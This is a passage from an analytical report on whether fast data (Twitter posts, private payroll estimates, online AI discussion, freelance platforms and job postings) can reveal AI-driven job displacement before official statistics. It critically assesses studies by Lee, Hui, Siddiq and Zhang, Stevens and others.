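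Lee's team applied it to 31.5 million American users. Each day they calculated the share of active users who had disclosed unemployment in the previous seven days, then reweighted that share by age, gender and state, because Twitter's users are younger than the workforce. For example, if under-30s make up 60% of active users but 25% of the labor force, and 20 in 10,000 of them post about losing work compared with 5 in 10,000 older users, the raw share is 14 in 10,000. Reweighting by age lowers it to about 9 in 10,000 (0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 5).

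Lee, Tonneau and colleagues' *Supplementary Information* sets out the forecasting model, which has the same structure as the equation above. They fitted it on 2016–2019, tested it on the 156 weeks of 2020–2022, and refitted it each week using only the data available on that day. Averaged over the two weeks before each official release, errors were 54.3% lower than the benchmark's. The reduction was 28.5% with the old phrase list in place of the classifier, and 38.6% with the classifier but no demographic reweighting. Reweighting therefore helped a lot, even though the software that guessed users' ages from their profiles was not very accurate.

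The benchmark was weaker than it appears in the headline comparison. The economists' consensus comes out on the Friday before the measured week ends, so for 8 of the 14 days in the average, the benchmark could use only past claims.

### How much of the gain comes from 2020

The study's most impressive result is its prediction for one week early in the pandemic. On Friday, March 20, 2020, as businesses were closing, the benchmark model predicted about 330,000 claims for the week, while the classifier's model predicted 2.66 million. The official figure, published six days later, was 2.9 million. The classifier's model was off by only 8%, even though it was trained on four calm years and had to extrapolate far beyond that data.

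That week also dominates the average. The benchmark missed by 2.57 million claims, which would have given it an RMSE of 2.57 million ÷ √156, or about 206,000, even if it had been exactly right in the other 155 weeks. That is not far below the total number of claims in a normal week. The Twitter model's miss of 240,000 contributes only about 19,000 on the same basis. So the 54.3% figure mostly reflects how the models performed in the spring of 2020.

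Lee and colleagues checked whether their model's gain held outside the shock. The model beat the alternatives in each of the three years, and its error was only 15% higher in the weeks when the public searched least about unemployment than in the weeks when it searched most. The gain outside the shock is probably real. But 2021 and 2022 were also unusual years, and they did not test the model on a slow, quiet rise in job losses.

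The pandemic also required human judgment. The researchers let the model's coefficients take different values from late February to the end of May 2020, because emergency benefits had changed who could claim. They made this change only after the period had ended, so they didn't use hindsight, but they still had to decide when the unusual period began and ended. An analyst watching AI displacement would face the same choice without knowing whether the disruption was temporary.

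Federal Reserve economists Aizenman, Brennan and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on tweets in *Measuring Job Loss during the Pandemic Recession in Real Time*. They found that its output tracked official measures of unemployment, especially closely during the pandemic recession.

Fast data can also reveal mistakes in official data. In May 2020 Connecticut's reported claims jumped from 36,148 to 298,680 in a week. The Twitter index showed no such jump, and the state corrected the figure to 30,046 a week later.

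### Losing the data

Nobody outside Twitter, now X, can easily run this model today because the company has restricted access to its data since 2023. *Traditional or social media which capture employment better* reports that another Twitter series, an index of economic uncertainty, stops in mid-April 2023 because the company ended free access for academics. A competing index built from newspapers goes back to 1985 and is still updated regularly.

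A smaller sample could help if researchers choose its users carefully. Lee's team found that keeping only the half of users most likely to disclose unemployment raised errors by 13%, compared with 44% for a random half. But researchers need the full data first to identify the users most likely to disclose.

AI-written posts are a newer problem, and the study's data end in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. The researchers had to delete near-identical tweets about holiday cash giveaways because these created false spikes in estimated unemployment. That filter depends on spammers copying and pasting, but a language model can word every begging post differently, so the same scam would now pass as thousands of separate people who have lost their jobs. Automated accounts that never mention work would lower the index by inflating the number of active users. If a quarter of active accounts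 became bots of this kind, the index would fall by a quarter with no change in unemployment. The classifier and any model built on it would need new labels.

### The 2025 shutdown

The federal government shut down for 43 days starting October 1, 2025. BLS had already collected its September payroll data but did not publish them until November 20. For seven weeks, people had to rely on private estimates of September employment. The delay created an accidental experiment, because the private firms could not adjust their numbers to match the official one.

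*Alternative economic data fills gap in government numbers* (Hoffman, 2025) collected three of these estimates. ADP used payroll records. Revelio, a workforce data firm, used online career profiles and job postings. The investment firm Carlyle used data from its 277 portfolio companies, which employ 730,000 people. The economists' consensus and the official figure for private employers alone come from CME Group's *US: Employment Situation*.

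| Estimate for September 2025 | Change in jobs | First official figure for the same group | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP (private employers only) | −32,000 | +97,000 | 129,000 |
| Carlyle | +17,000 | +119,000 | 102,000 |
| Economists' consensus | +50,000 | +119,000 | 69,000 |
| Revelio | +60,000 | +119,000 | 59,000 |

All four estimates were too low, and only Revelio's was closer than the economists' forecast. BLS then cut the official gain to 108,000 and, in February 2026, to 76,000. Revelio missed that last figure by 16,000 and Carlyle by 59,000. BLS's three-month averages imply a revised gain of about 67,000 for private employers, so ADP's estimate, which showed a loss, was still about 100,000 too low.

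One month of data isn't enough to rank the private estimates or to conclude that Revelio is the one to follow. According to BLS, a monthly change has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant, so even the first official estimate, a gain of 119,000, could have been noise. The private estimates differed by up to 92,000, which is less than the official survey can reliably measure.

BLS later estimated that the economy lost 140,000 jobs in October, almost entirely in government, as private employment barely changed. ADP counts only private jobs, so it could not have shown this loss. Gusto, which runs payroll for more than 400,000 small businesses, reported that firms with fewer than 50 employees lost 5,900 jobs that month, according to the Richmond Fed. There is no official monthly count by firm size to check this figure against.

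Payroll firms can't estimate the unemployment rate, so the Chicago Fed's nowcast was the main substitute. Its September estimate was 4.34%, up from 4.32% in August, according to MNI's *US DATA*. The official September rate was 4.4%. The nowcast for November was 4.44%, according to investingLive's *Chicago Fed unemployment tracker 4.44% vs 4.46% prior* (2025), and the official November rate, as of February, was 4.5%.

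Those errors are small, but the simplest benchmark, which assumes that unemployment stays at the last published rate, did equally well. It gave 4.3% for September and 4.4% for November, the same as the nowcast rounded to one decimal place. In a calm labor market, it is very hard to improve on a forecast of no change.

October's unemployment estimate of 4.46% can't be checked against an official figure, because BLS didn't collect the household survey that month. Kitco's *US unemployment rate rounds up to 4.4% in October, Chicago Fed estimates* (2025) quotes the bank's warning that its model would probably capture only part of the effect of furloughs. The shutdown sent home as many as 750,000 federal workers, or about 0.4% of the labor force. The model was based on how claims and searches move in ordinary months, and the shutdown made October unusual.

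### Private job counts against official ones

The Richmond Fed has compared private estimates of monthly private-sector job growth with the official ones over a longer period, 2022 to 2025. LinkUp, the third firm in the table, compiles job openings from employers' own websites.

| | ADP | Revelio | LinkUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with official monthly change | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Same direction as the official figure | 90% of months | 90% | 94% |
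| Within 25% of the official figure | 46% | 23% | about 30% |
| Within 10% of the official figure | 17% | 4% | about 10% |

ADP follows the trend well but usually misses the monthly number. The direction scores are much less impressive than they look, because employers added jobs in most of the 48 months and a series that showed a gain every time would also have scored highly. LinkUp has the best direction score and the worst correlation. ADP got the direction wrong in 5 months, 3 of them in the last six months of 2025, when job growth was close to zero and the direction was what people most wanted to know.

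ADP and BLS estimates for a single month can differ widely. In October 2024, ADP reported a gain of 221,000 jobs, while BLS estimated a loss of 1,000. In January 2026, the official private-sector gain was 172,000 jobs and ADP's was 22,000, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *January 2026 Employment Update* (2026).

Not every fast source does well in a sudden shock. In the pandemic, Twitter posts did well but payroll records did badly. ADP estimated that 6.1 million jobs were lost in April 2020, while BLS reported a loss of 19.6 million. The Richmond Fed warns that private estimates tend to be less precise in unusual periods, which is when policymakers most need them.

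Covering more people doesn't by itself make fast data accurate. Revelio's profiles cover about two-thirds of employed people and the official employer survey covers about 27%, yet Revelio's estimates are within 10% of the survey's only one month in 25. Collecting more profiles doesn't fix this, because people update their online profiles when it suits them and some never do.

Fast data match official data less closely for smaller areas. The Boston Fed's *How Closely Do Public and Private Labor Market Data Align* (2026) found that private data generally matched official data less well for New England and its states than for the country. It found limited evidence that this was due to differences in seasonal adjustment or in how each source assigns jobs to states. Lee's team saw a similar decline with Twitter data. The day before release, their model's typical error was 0.45 standard deviations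 for states and 0.73 for cities.

Private series can also drift for years without anyone noticing in the monthly figures. Intuit, which sells accounting software, publishes monthly changes in small-business employment. The Richmond Fed added up these changes from 2015 and compared the total with a yearly official count. The two agreed until 2017, but by 2023 Intuit's total was off by about 680,000 jobs, or 4.8% of small-business employment, mainly because it missed a surge in new businesses around the end of the pandemic. The error was visible only by comparison with the official count. Most private firms rely on such counts to correct their data, so private series can supplement official statistics but would get worse if the official statistics did.

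### Does online talk about AI predict job changes?

Cao, Hua and colleagues (2025) applied the method directly to AI in *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?* They counted Reddit posts and news articles about uses of large language models, sorted them by occupation, and tested whether the volume of discussion helped to predict job postings, net hiring, job tenure and time out of work. They calculated the last three from about 4 million LinkedIn profiles. They concluded that discussion predicts employment changes one to seven months in advance, which, if true, would be a much longer lead than any described above.

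Their main tool is the Granger test. It fits a model of, say, job postings using only past postings, then adds past discussion and checks whether the fit improves by more than chance would explain. This amounts to testing whether $\theta$ in the nowcast equation differs from zero.

The study ran so many tests that some results could look significant by chance. It covers 13 occupational groups, 2 sources of discussion and 4 outcomes, which makes 104 combinations, each tested at lags of one to seven months, for a total of 728 tests. If discussion predicted nothing, about 36 of them would still look significant at the usual 5% threshold, and any one combination would have a 30% chance of at least one false positive if the lags were independent. The paper's description of its method mentions no correction for this. For job postings it shows only results significant at 1%, a stricter threshold,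 but 728 tests at that level would still produce about 7 false positives.

The formal analysis also covers only 25 months, from June 2022 to June 2024, while a model with seven lags of both series has 15 coefficients to estimate. The study tested forecasts on data not used in training, which is the right kind of check, but each model was trained on only 10 months of data.

For net hiring, Reddit discussion gave significant results at short lags in six related occupational groups, which is probably too much clustering to be explained by chance alone. But a shared trend could produce the same pattern. Talk about language models surged after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while job postings had been falling since the middle of that year as the Federal Reserve raised interest rates. The analysis starts in June 2022 to avoid the turning point, but postings kept falling throughout the period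 studied, so almost anything that rose during 2023 could have appeared to predict the decline.

The pattern across occupations is also odd. Discussion predicts healthcare postings within a month, but computer postings only after five months. If employers were replacing workers with AI, the effect should appear in programming jobs well before nursing jobs. A Granger test also shows only that discussion helps predict postings, not that AI caused jobs to fall, or even that they fell.

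Researchers could now test the seven-month lead fairly by fixing one lag for each occupation using the 2022–2024 data, publishing those lags, and checking whether they predict the period since July 2024. Until someone does this, the lead is a hypothesis.

### From a national total to a single occupation

Apart from that study, the leads over official data are short. Lee's team forecast claims up to two weeks before release. The Chicago Fed published its final estimate of the September 2025 unemployment rate on October 2, a day before the official rate was due (Reuters, *US unemployment rate likely steady at 4.3% in September, Chicago Fed says*, 2025), and its earlier estimate for each month comes out only weeks ahead. ADP (2026) published its weekly figure for the four weeks ending September 5 on September 22, 17 days later, while the official jobs report takes about three weeks. ADP's main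 advantage is that it updates every week instead of waiting for the next monthly survey, although its four-week average blurs sudden changes.

Displacement in particular occupations is in some ways harder to nowcast than any of these, because a nowcast is trained on a long official series. Lee's team had 208 observations of weekly claims to train on. The occupational survey is annual, so a decade of data on claims clerks is ten observations, too few to estimate a model with even a handful of coefficients.

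Fast data also scores lowest by this method when change is slow. Suppose an occupation of 350,000 people shrinks by 10% over two years. It loses about 1,460 jobs a month, or 0.4%. A benchmark that assumes no change from last month would be off by 0.4%, and nearly all of that error would vanish if the benchmark also followed the recent trend. A fast series could be the first to show that the decline had started and still barely reduce the forecast error. A loss of 1,460 jobs is also only about one-eightieth of the smallest monthly change in total national employment that BLS considers significant.

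Displacement could also come suddenly, as Gans and Goldfarb's model allows. Posts about losing work would probably show mass layoffs within days, as they did in March 2020, if researchers could still get the posts. But they would not show the cause, because the classifier counts job losses to software and to a recession the same way, and few posts mention an occupation.

Both problems are reasons to compare groups of workers over time instead of predicting a published total. Analysts can do this with payroll records that separate workers by age and occupation, or with freelance contracts sorted by type of work. The comparison doesn't need an official monthly figure for each occupation, but it loses the main advantage of a nowcast, which is that the correct figure is eventually published. An analyst who claims to have found displacement among claims clerks may wait a year for a number that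 could prove them wrong, so analysts need some basis other than a record of past forecasts for deciding how large a gap should trigger an alarm.

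## Do freelance platforms show displacement first?

Freelance platforms did show early effects of AI. Within about eight months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, freelance copyeditors and proofreaders were getting fewer contracts and earning less, compared with freelancers whose work AI affected less. But nobody appears to have tested whether that drop predicted losses among employees. Most of the recent figures also come from companies with a commercial interest in how people interpret them.

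### Why freelancers might go first

*AI's first substitution*, published by Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company, gives two reasons why AI might displace freelancers before employees. One is that a firm can drop a freelancer without paying severance. The other is that freelancers usually sell single tasks, such as a blog post or a logo, so a tool that does the task replaces the whole purchase. An employee's job includes many tasks, so an insurance claims clerk who no longer drafts letters still has to match records and meet claimants.

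Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou, who studied the freelance marketplace Upwork, make a similar case in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* They add that freelancers often complete several projects a month, which gives researchers enough data to see a change quickly.

The same flexibility makes freelance demand sensitive to everything else. A firm worried about a recession will also cut freelancers before staff, so a quick drop in demand doesn't show that AI caused it. Firms can also shift work toward freelancers. A reader commenting on Ramp Economics Lab's *AI's First Substitution*, the newsletter version of Ramp's article, wrote that most companies they knew had hired more contractors because they were under pressure to keep headcount low. That is one person's impression, but if the pattern is common, freelance work could grow while employment shrinks.

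Cheap labor could also delay the effect. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of online freelancing in Kenya, argues that substitution may not show clearly in much of the gig economy while platform workers cost little and AI still makes errors. If an employee paid $40 an hour needs half an hour to check and fix an AI draft, that costs $20, so a firm that can buy a clean draft from a freelancer for $15 would pay more by switching.

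### Four different measures

Platform data contain at least four measures of demand, and they can move in different directions.

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs posted | Work that clients advertise | Clients may never hire, and AI tools now draft posts |
| Contracts signed | Work that clients bought | A one-hour fix counts the same as a three-month project |
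| Hourly rate | The price of an hour | It leaves out fixed-price work, and the average depends on the mix of jobs |
| Monthly earnings | A freelancer's income on the platform | It leaves out clients found elsewhere |

Hourly rates leave out fixed-price work, which makes up 61% of the Upwork contracts that Siddiq and Zhang (2026) collected for *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*.

Earnings can also fall while postings, contracts and hourly rates stay the same. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, most of whom used generative AI. Their accounts suggest that when clients use the same tools as workers, prices come to be based on the shorter working time. For example, a translator who does four documents a month, at ten hours each and $25 an hour, earns $1,000. If AI cuts the time to five hours per document and the clients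 know it, there are still four postings and four contracts at $25 an hour, but the translator earns $500. The 20 hours saved bring in money only if the translator finds other work to fill them.

### The first studies

Hui, Reshef and Zhou used two launches as natural experiments. The image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out within a month of each other in 2022, and ChatGPT followed in November. They compared freelancers in affected work (graphic designers for the image generators, copyeditors and proofreaders for ChatGPT) with freelancers in work such as administrative services and video editing. After each launch, affected freelancers' contracts per month fell by about 2% and their monthly earnings by about 5%.

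Having two launch dates makes the declines easier to attribute to AI, because a general slump would have had to hit designers after one date and proofreaders after the other to produce the same result. If contracts fell 2% and earnings fell 5%, earnings per contract fell by about 3%, because 0.95 ÷ 0.98 is 0.97. Lower rates, shorter projects or the loss of the best-paid work could each explain that drop. The loss of the best-paid work explains at least part of it, since freelancers with the strongest records lost the most. The data end six to eight months after each launch, when the declines were still growing.

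Ole Teutloff and colleagues sorted skills into those that language models can replace and those they make more useful. They found that demand in online labor markets for replaceable skills such as writing and translation fell by 20–50%, while demand for AI-specific work rose. Demand for novices fell even in work that AI complements. These results are reported in *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review that Teutloff co-wrote.

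The gap between 2% and 20–50% arises partly because an occupation mixes skills that AI can replace with skills it can't, so averaging over the occupation dilutes the effect. Freelancers can also switch to other kinds of work. A copywriter who loses blog posts may pick up video scripts, so demand for blog posts can collapse while the copywriter's contract count barely changes. Demand for narrow skills is therefore useful as an early warning, but measuring the effect on people's incomes requires earnings data.

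AI seems to displace simple freelance work first, and did so before ChatGPT. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) summarizes a study of a design platform where clients ran fewer contests for simple, lower-tier logos after the platform introduced an AI logo maker.

### How the average rate can rise while pay falls

When clients stop buying simple jobs on a freelance platform, the average hourly rate goes up because those jobs tend to pay less.

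| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Simple jobs at $20 an hour | 60 | 30 |
| Complex jobs at $60 an hour | 40 | 40 |
| Average rate | $36 | about $43 |
| Total pay | $3,600 | $3,000 |

The average rate rises 19% and total pay falls 17%, though nobody's rate changed. The higher average is a composition effect, but a press release could present it as good news for freelancers.

Upwork's real figures have moved in a similar way. Upwork (2026) told investors that client spending per contract rose 9% on the year in the third quarter, to its highest ever, and that spending per active client reached a record $5,418. Revenue fell 8%, from $201.7 million a year earlier (Upwork, 2025) to $186 million. If client spending fell as much as revenue did, the number of contracts fell by about 15%. Upwork is also courting larger clients, which partly explains the shift toward bigger contracts.

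The premium for AI work shrinks for the same reason. In July, Upwork (2026) announced that freelancers doing AI work on its marketplace earned 34% more per hour than those who did not. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork, compared the hourly rates that clients post. AI-related jobs offered 9% more on average, but only 1.5% more than other jobs in the same category and month. Most of the gap arose because AI jobs are concentrated in better-paid kinds of work. Upwork's announcement mentions no similar adjustment to the 34% figure, though that figure measures earnings rather than posted rates, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

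AI-related contracts are larger, however. They involve about 41% more hours in their first 90 days, after the same adjustment, and fixed-price AI projects have budgets about 52% higher. This is another reason not to read a rising price per project as a rising price for labor.

It is hard to say which freelance jobs are AI jobs. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that nearly half of the freelancers in a company survey had used AI on their latest project, but only 16% of job postings mentioned AI. In the second quarter of 2026, Upwork put its "AI-related work" at about $330 million a year, or roughly $82 million a quarter. In the third quarter, it reported $112 million from "AI-skilled talent". Either this work grew by more than a third in three months or the two labels cover different things.

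### What clients value now

Siddiq and Zhang have the longest run of contract data. They tracked 49,610 Upwork freelancers who had at least one contract in 2022, covering 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They scored each job category with the 2023 exposure ratings, giving no weight to tasks that need extra software. Translation had the highest exposure score.

After ChatGPT's release, contracts per freelancer fell about 7% in the most exposed category relative to an unexposed one. The gap was 9.6% in the last four quarters, so it was still widening more than three years after the release. For a freelancer of average exposure, the 7% estimate implies a little over 2% fewer contracts, close to what Hui, Reshef and Zhou found.

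Siddiq and Zhang were mainly interested in how clients choose freelancers. They predicted each freelancer's number of contracts per quarter from their service description, education and work history, platform reputation, and hourly rate, using a language model to convert the text into numbers. They then refitted the prediction with all 16 combinations of these four components and averaged how much adding each one changed the result. In the most exposed category, the combined contribution of the three components other than price fell by 7.8% relative to an unexposed category, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. Siddiq and Zhang take this as a sign of commoditization, meaning that clients care less about who does the work and more about what it costs.

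The 7.8% is weaker evidence than it appears. The four contributions add up to predicted demand, so when contracts fall, at least some contributions must fall too, as Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge. Profiles also include the freelancer's trade. If clients simply bought less translation, the word "translator" would contribute less to the prediction, even if clients choosing between two translators valued experience as much as ever. The rise in price's contribution is harder to dismiss, although that contribution was already changing slightly before ChatGPT. Two more direct checks found that, in exposed categories, freelancers with strong profiles lost more of their advantage and demand moved from expensive freelancers to cheaper ones.

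That second shift lowers the average rate without anyone cutting their price, whereas the loss of simple jobs raises it. A flat average could therefore hide two large changes. Comparing pay for the same kind of task over time corrects for the loss of simple jobs, and following the same freelancers corrects for the second shift.

Siddiq and Zhang collected freelancer profiles in a single snapshot in March 2026, so their sample omits people who had closed their accounts by then, which probably makes the losses look smaller than they were. It also omits anyone who joined after 2022, and these newcomers may have won some of the contracts that established freelancers lost. The study shows that established freelancers in exposed work did worse, but not how much total demand fell.

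### ChatGPT use against Upwork postings

Chin and colleagues tried to observe substitution more directly. They sorted about 36,900 ChatGPT conversations into Upwork's job categories and divided each category's share of conversations in late 2025 by its share of Upwork postings in early 2023. A high ratio means the task is far more common on ChatGPT than it was on Upwork. If ChatGPT replaces freelancers, categories with high ratios should lose share on Upwork.

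In 43 of 63 categories, heavy ChatGPT use coincided with a falling share of postings, or light use with a rising share. Content writing fitted this pattern best, since people used ChatGPT for it heavily and its postings fell at more than twice the rate of postings overall. Video and animation also fitted, with little ChatGPT use and postings that grew by about a third relative to the marketplace. Of the 20 exceptions, six categories gained share despite heavy use and 14 lost share despite light use.

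If use and the change in postings were unrelated and each category had an even chance of fitting the pattern, about 32 would fit, and 43 or more would fit less than 1% of the time. The way the ratio works makes the result slightly more convincing, because an unusually high Upwork share in early 2023 would lower a category's ratio and also make its share appear to fall later. That would produce light use with falling postings, the opposite of the observed pattern.

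But the pattern does not hold for web development, the category with the biggest recent loss. Its share of Upwork postings fell by almost 2 percentage points between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, yet it accounts for under 0.5% of the ChatGPT conversations. Programmers may be using dedicated coding tools instead of the chat window, and the sample of consumer ChatGPT accounts would not include that use. If so, the comparison is least reliable where AI may be replacing the most paid work.

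The comparison group in the first Upwork study has also become less reliable. It included data entry, which Hui, Reshef and Zhou expected early AI tools to affect little. Between early 2025 and early 2026, data entry and transcription's share of Upwork postings fell by about a fifth. As AI takes on more kinds of work, researchers run out of unaffected freelancers to compare with, and the measured effect shrinks even if the real one grows.

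Chin and colleagues state that their figures don't identify a causal effect. Shares also add up to 100%, so when some categories gain share, others must lose it, whatever happens to the total.

### AI can shrink a platform without replacing freelancers

Upwork's active clients fell 4% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, to 763,000, and client spending fell 3.6%, according to PYMNTS. The company had earlier identified about a tenth of its client spending as more exposed to automation, and its chief executive, Hayden Brown, said this part was shrinking faster than expected. If the entire fall in spending had come from that tenth, it would have shrunk by more than a third.

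Upwork's decline probably didn't come entirely from AI replacing freelancers. The company also blamed changes to Google search, which send it fewer new clients, and its forecast assumed no improvement in a weak labor market. In its third-quarter results, it added that people increasingly ask AI assistants for recommendations instead of searching the web. The platform can lose business this way even if clients still hire people elsewhere.

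Fiverr, a rival marketplace, has a similar problem. Globes' *Fiverr cuts guidance as AI bites* (2026) reported that the company cut its 2026 forecast in July and turned to more complex projects. Its third-quarter revenue of $90.9 million beat the July forecast, a range that started at $80 million, but its managers expect weaker traffic from online search to continue into 2027, according to Edgeman (2026), in *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*. When both platforms decline together, lost search traffic could explain it as well as work lost to AI could.

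The number of jobs posted may become unreliable for a different reason. Since August, AI agents have been able to connect to Upwork's marketplace, search for freelancers and draft job posts. A client who once spent 20 minutes describing a project can now produce several descriptions in a minute, so postings could rise without any increase in hiring.

### Three cents of AI for every dollar of freelance work

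Ramp records what its business customers pay and to whom, so lost search traffic affects its data less. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used these records to track customers' spending on seven marketplaces, including Upwork and Fiverr, and on two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Between the last quarter of 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of customers' spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85%.

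The paper's best-known estimate is that firms spent 3 cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance marketplaces. Stevens ranked firms by how heavily they relied on marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022. He then estimated how much more the heaviest users had changed their AI and freelance spending by late 2025 than the lightest users had, and divided the AI estimate by the freelance one. The same calculation for the next-heaviest group gave 30 cents. Stevens thinks the true figure lies between the two, a tenfold range.

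Even the low figure of 3 cents per dollar is uncertain. The roughly 25-fold savings cited in Ramp's article would mean 4 cents. The paper's rounded estimates for the heaviest users, a fall of 15 percentage points in the freelance share and a rise of 0.8 points in the AI share, give about 5 cents.

More importantly, the ratio does not measure the cost of replacing a freelancer, because it leaves out staff time and AI from Google and Microsoft. If an employee paid $40 an hour spends an hour and $3 of AI on an article that a freelancer used to write for $100, the firm saves $57, not $97. The ratio also counts every dollar cut from freelance work as a dollar replaced by AI. If half of the cut had some other cause, the AI cost per dollar replaced would be twice as high.

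The fall from 0.66% to 0.14% has three possible explanations besides AI.

Stevens followed only firms that were already spending through Ramp in 2021 and that bought freelance work in both of the first two quarters of 2022, so a change in customer mix from new firms joining Ramp can't explain the fall. But firms in this sample can stop using freelancers, while firms that started later never enter it. If 1,000 firms each used a marketplace in a random half of all quarters, about 500 would use one in any given quarter. Three years later, about 250 of those 500 would be using one, along with about 250 firms outside the sample. Half the sample would seem to have quit, with no change in total demand. Stevens reports that more than half of his firms had stopped by the second quarter of 2025. Real firms buy more consistently than this, and requiring two quarters in a row removes many occasional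 users, so this effect probably explains only part of the drop.

The freelance share of spending can also fall because total spending grows. If a firm kept its freelance spending constant, its total spending would have to grow 4.7-fold for the share to fall from 0.66% to 0.14%. Stevens found that marketplace spending in dollars was shrinking by the third quarter of 2024 and kept shrinking. Before that, growth in other spending may account for much of the falling share.

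The last explanation is the end of the pandemic boom. The starting point is late 2021, when interest rates were low and remote hiring was heavy, and rates then rose through 2022. The firms that relied most on freelancers were already cutting back between the end of 2021 and early 2022, well before ChatGPT. Stevens acknowledges this but replies that the later fall was much larger and lasted. He has a fair point about size, but firms that rely heavily on freelancers may also be young companies that higher interest rates hurt more, and his comparison can't separate that effect from AI's.

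The totals also suggest that replacing freelancers is a small part of why firms buy AI. Marketplaces lost 0.52 points of spending while AI gained 2.85, more than five times as much. I give this comparison more weight than the 3-cent estimate because it doesn't rely on a regression.

### How far to trust the publishers

Upwork earns money when clients hire freelancers, so it gains if people believe that AI makes skilled freelancers more valuable. In its July announcement, Upwork called freelancers' earnings and behavior "a reliable early signal" for the wider labor market but offered no test of this. It also reported that the share of skilled US knowledge workers who freelance rose from 28% to 38% in one year. Over about the same period, Upwork lost clients. Both can be true if freelancers find work elsewhere, but then Upwork's volume is a poor guide to freelancing.

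Upwork's statements to investors deserve more trust, especially when the news is bad. The company had little to gain from admitting that automation was eroding part of its business faster than expected. Its shares fell about 20% in after-hours trading the day it said so and cut its forecast.

OpenAI also has an interest in the joint report, since it sells the possible substitute and would rather not be known for eliminating jobs. The report's summary says there is no simple substitution pattern, and only the figures further in show that two-thirds of categories fit one.

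Ramp's main incentive is to attract attention, and a 25-fold saving does that. Its article says that replacing freelancers at some firms doesn't imply job losses overall, but it also says AI will create more roles than it destroys, which its data can't show. Outsiders can't rerun the analysis because the payment records are private. Upwork profiles are public, so Siddiq and Zhang could study them without working for Upwork.

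### Do freelance data lead wider employment?

No published study appears to have tested whether freelance platforms show displacement before other employment data do, or how many months earlier, so they are hard to act on as a warning. Freelance contracts in work exposed to AI were falling by mid-2023. As of March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory still found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed American workers. These dates suggest that either the lead is longer than two and a half years or the freelance decline was a false alarm for employees.

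The closest thing to a test comes from Ramp. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) linked Ramp's payment records to Revelio's workforce profiles for 21,559 US firms. Firms that spent the most on AI per employee had about 10% more staff, and 12% more entry-level staff, over the following two years than similar firms that had not yet adopted it. Firms that spent less on AI showed no significant change. So among Ramp's customers, freelancers lost work to AI while the firms that spent the most on AI were hiring.

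This is moderate evidence against the idea that freelance cuts predict staff cuts. The two studies cover different sets of firms, and nobody has checked whether the firms that dropped freelancers went on to cut staff. Heavy adopters were also already growing faster. Kharazian and colleagues compared them with later adopters to allow for this, but expecting to grow may lead a firm both to buy AI and to hire people.

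A proper test would match Upwork's categories to occupations, record when contracts fell in each category, and check whether employment in the matching occupation fell a set number of months later, with that number chosen in advance for the same reasons as in the Reddit study. Ramp could run a firm-level version now because it already has both sets of data.

Freelance platform data reach the public slowly. Upwork logs contracts as clients sign them but reports totals once a quarter. Its figures for April to June 2026 came out on August 10, more than a month after the official jobs report for June, and did not break down contracts by type of work. An outside analyst would need monthly counts by category to see displacement on freelance platforms before it appears in official statistics.

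## What can job postings and their wording reveal?

Analysts can see job adverts within days and sort them by occupation, while the official job openings survey is slower and has breakdowns only by industry. American postings for jobs exposed to AI have fallen relative to other postings, but economists using the same supplier's data disagree about how much of the fall AI caused. The wording of adverts can also reveal when an employer keeps advertising the same job but changes the work it involves, which a count of postings would miss.

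### How an advert becomes a data point

Most of the American studies use data bought from Lightcast, a labor-market data company. According to Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology*, the company collects postings from over 220,000 current and past sources, mainly job boards and employers' websites. Postings on the sites it checks daily enter the data within 36 hours, and a small percentage arrive up to 14 days late. Lightcast has September's postings ready a few days into October.

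One vacancy often appears on many sites, so Lightcast removes duplicates. For 60 days it treats any advert with the same job title, employer and location as a copy of the first. This rule and an earlier check on each site together remove up to 80% of the adverts it collects. An insurer that advertises for claims clerks in one city adds one posting to the count whether it wants one clerk or fifty, although Lightcast also collects the number of openings. If the insurer advertises the same job on different sites all year, it adds six postings, because a new 60-day window opens whenever the old one ends. Lightcast warns that postings aren't the same as vacancies and calls them a measure of "recruitment marketing".

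Lightcast assigns occupations using rules written by its staff, then uses a machine-learning model for adverts that no rule fits. Each month it reruns the newest rules and models over its whole archive, so when it added the skill "Generative AI Agents" in January 2025, it could also tag adverts from earlier years. This keeps old and new postings comparable but can change past figures. As with ADP's yearly adjustment, anyone testing how soon a change showed up in postings therefore needs copies of the data saved at the time.

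Lightcast also deletes about 1% of postings as bad data, and its examples of spam include gig-work and trucking adverts. If self-driving trucks began to replace drivers, some of the evidence could be in the deleted postings.

### The dispute over counts

*Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, a World Bank paper by Liu, Wang and Yu (2025), analyzes 285 million Lightcast job postings from the start of 2018 to mid-2025. It scores each occupation on its exposure to AI and on substitution, meaning how likely employers are to replace the worker, and compares occupations above and below the median substitution score, holding exposure about equal. After ChatGPT's release, postings in the more replaceable half fell by an average of 12% relative to the other half. The gap was 6% in the first year and 18% by the third. It reached 40% in administrative support and 30% in professional services.

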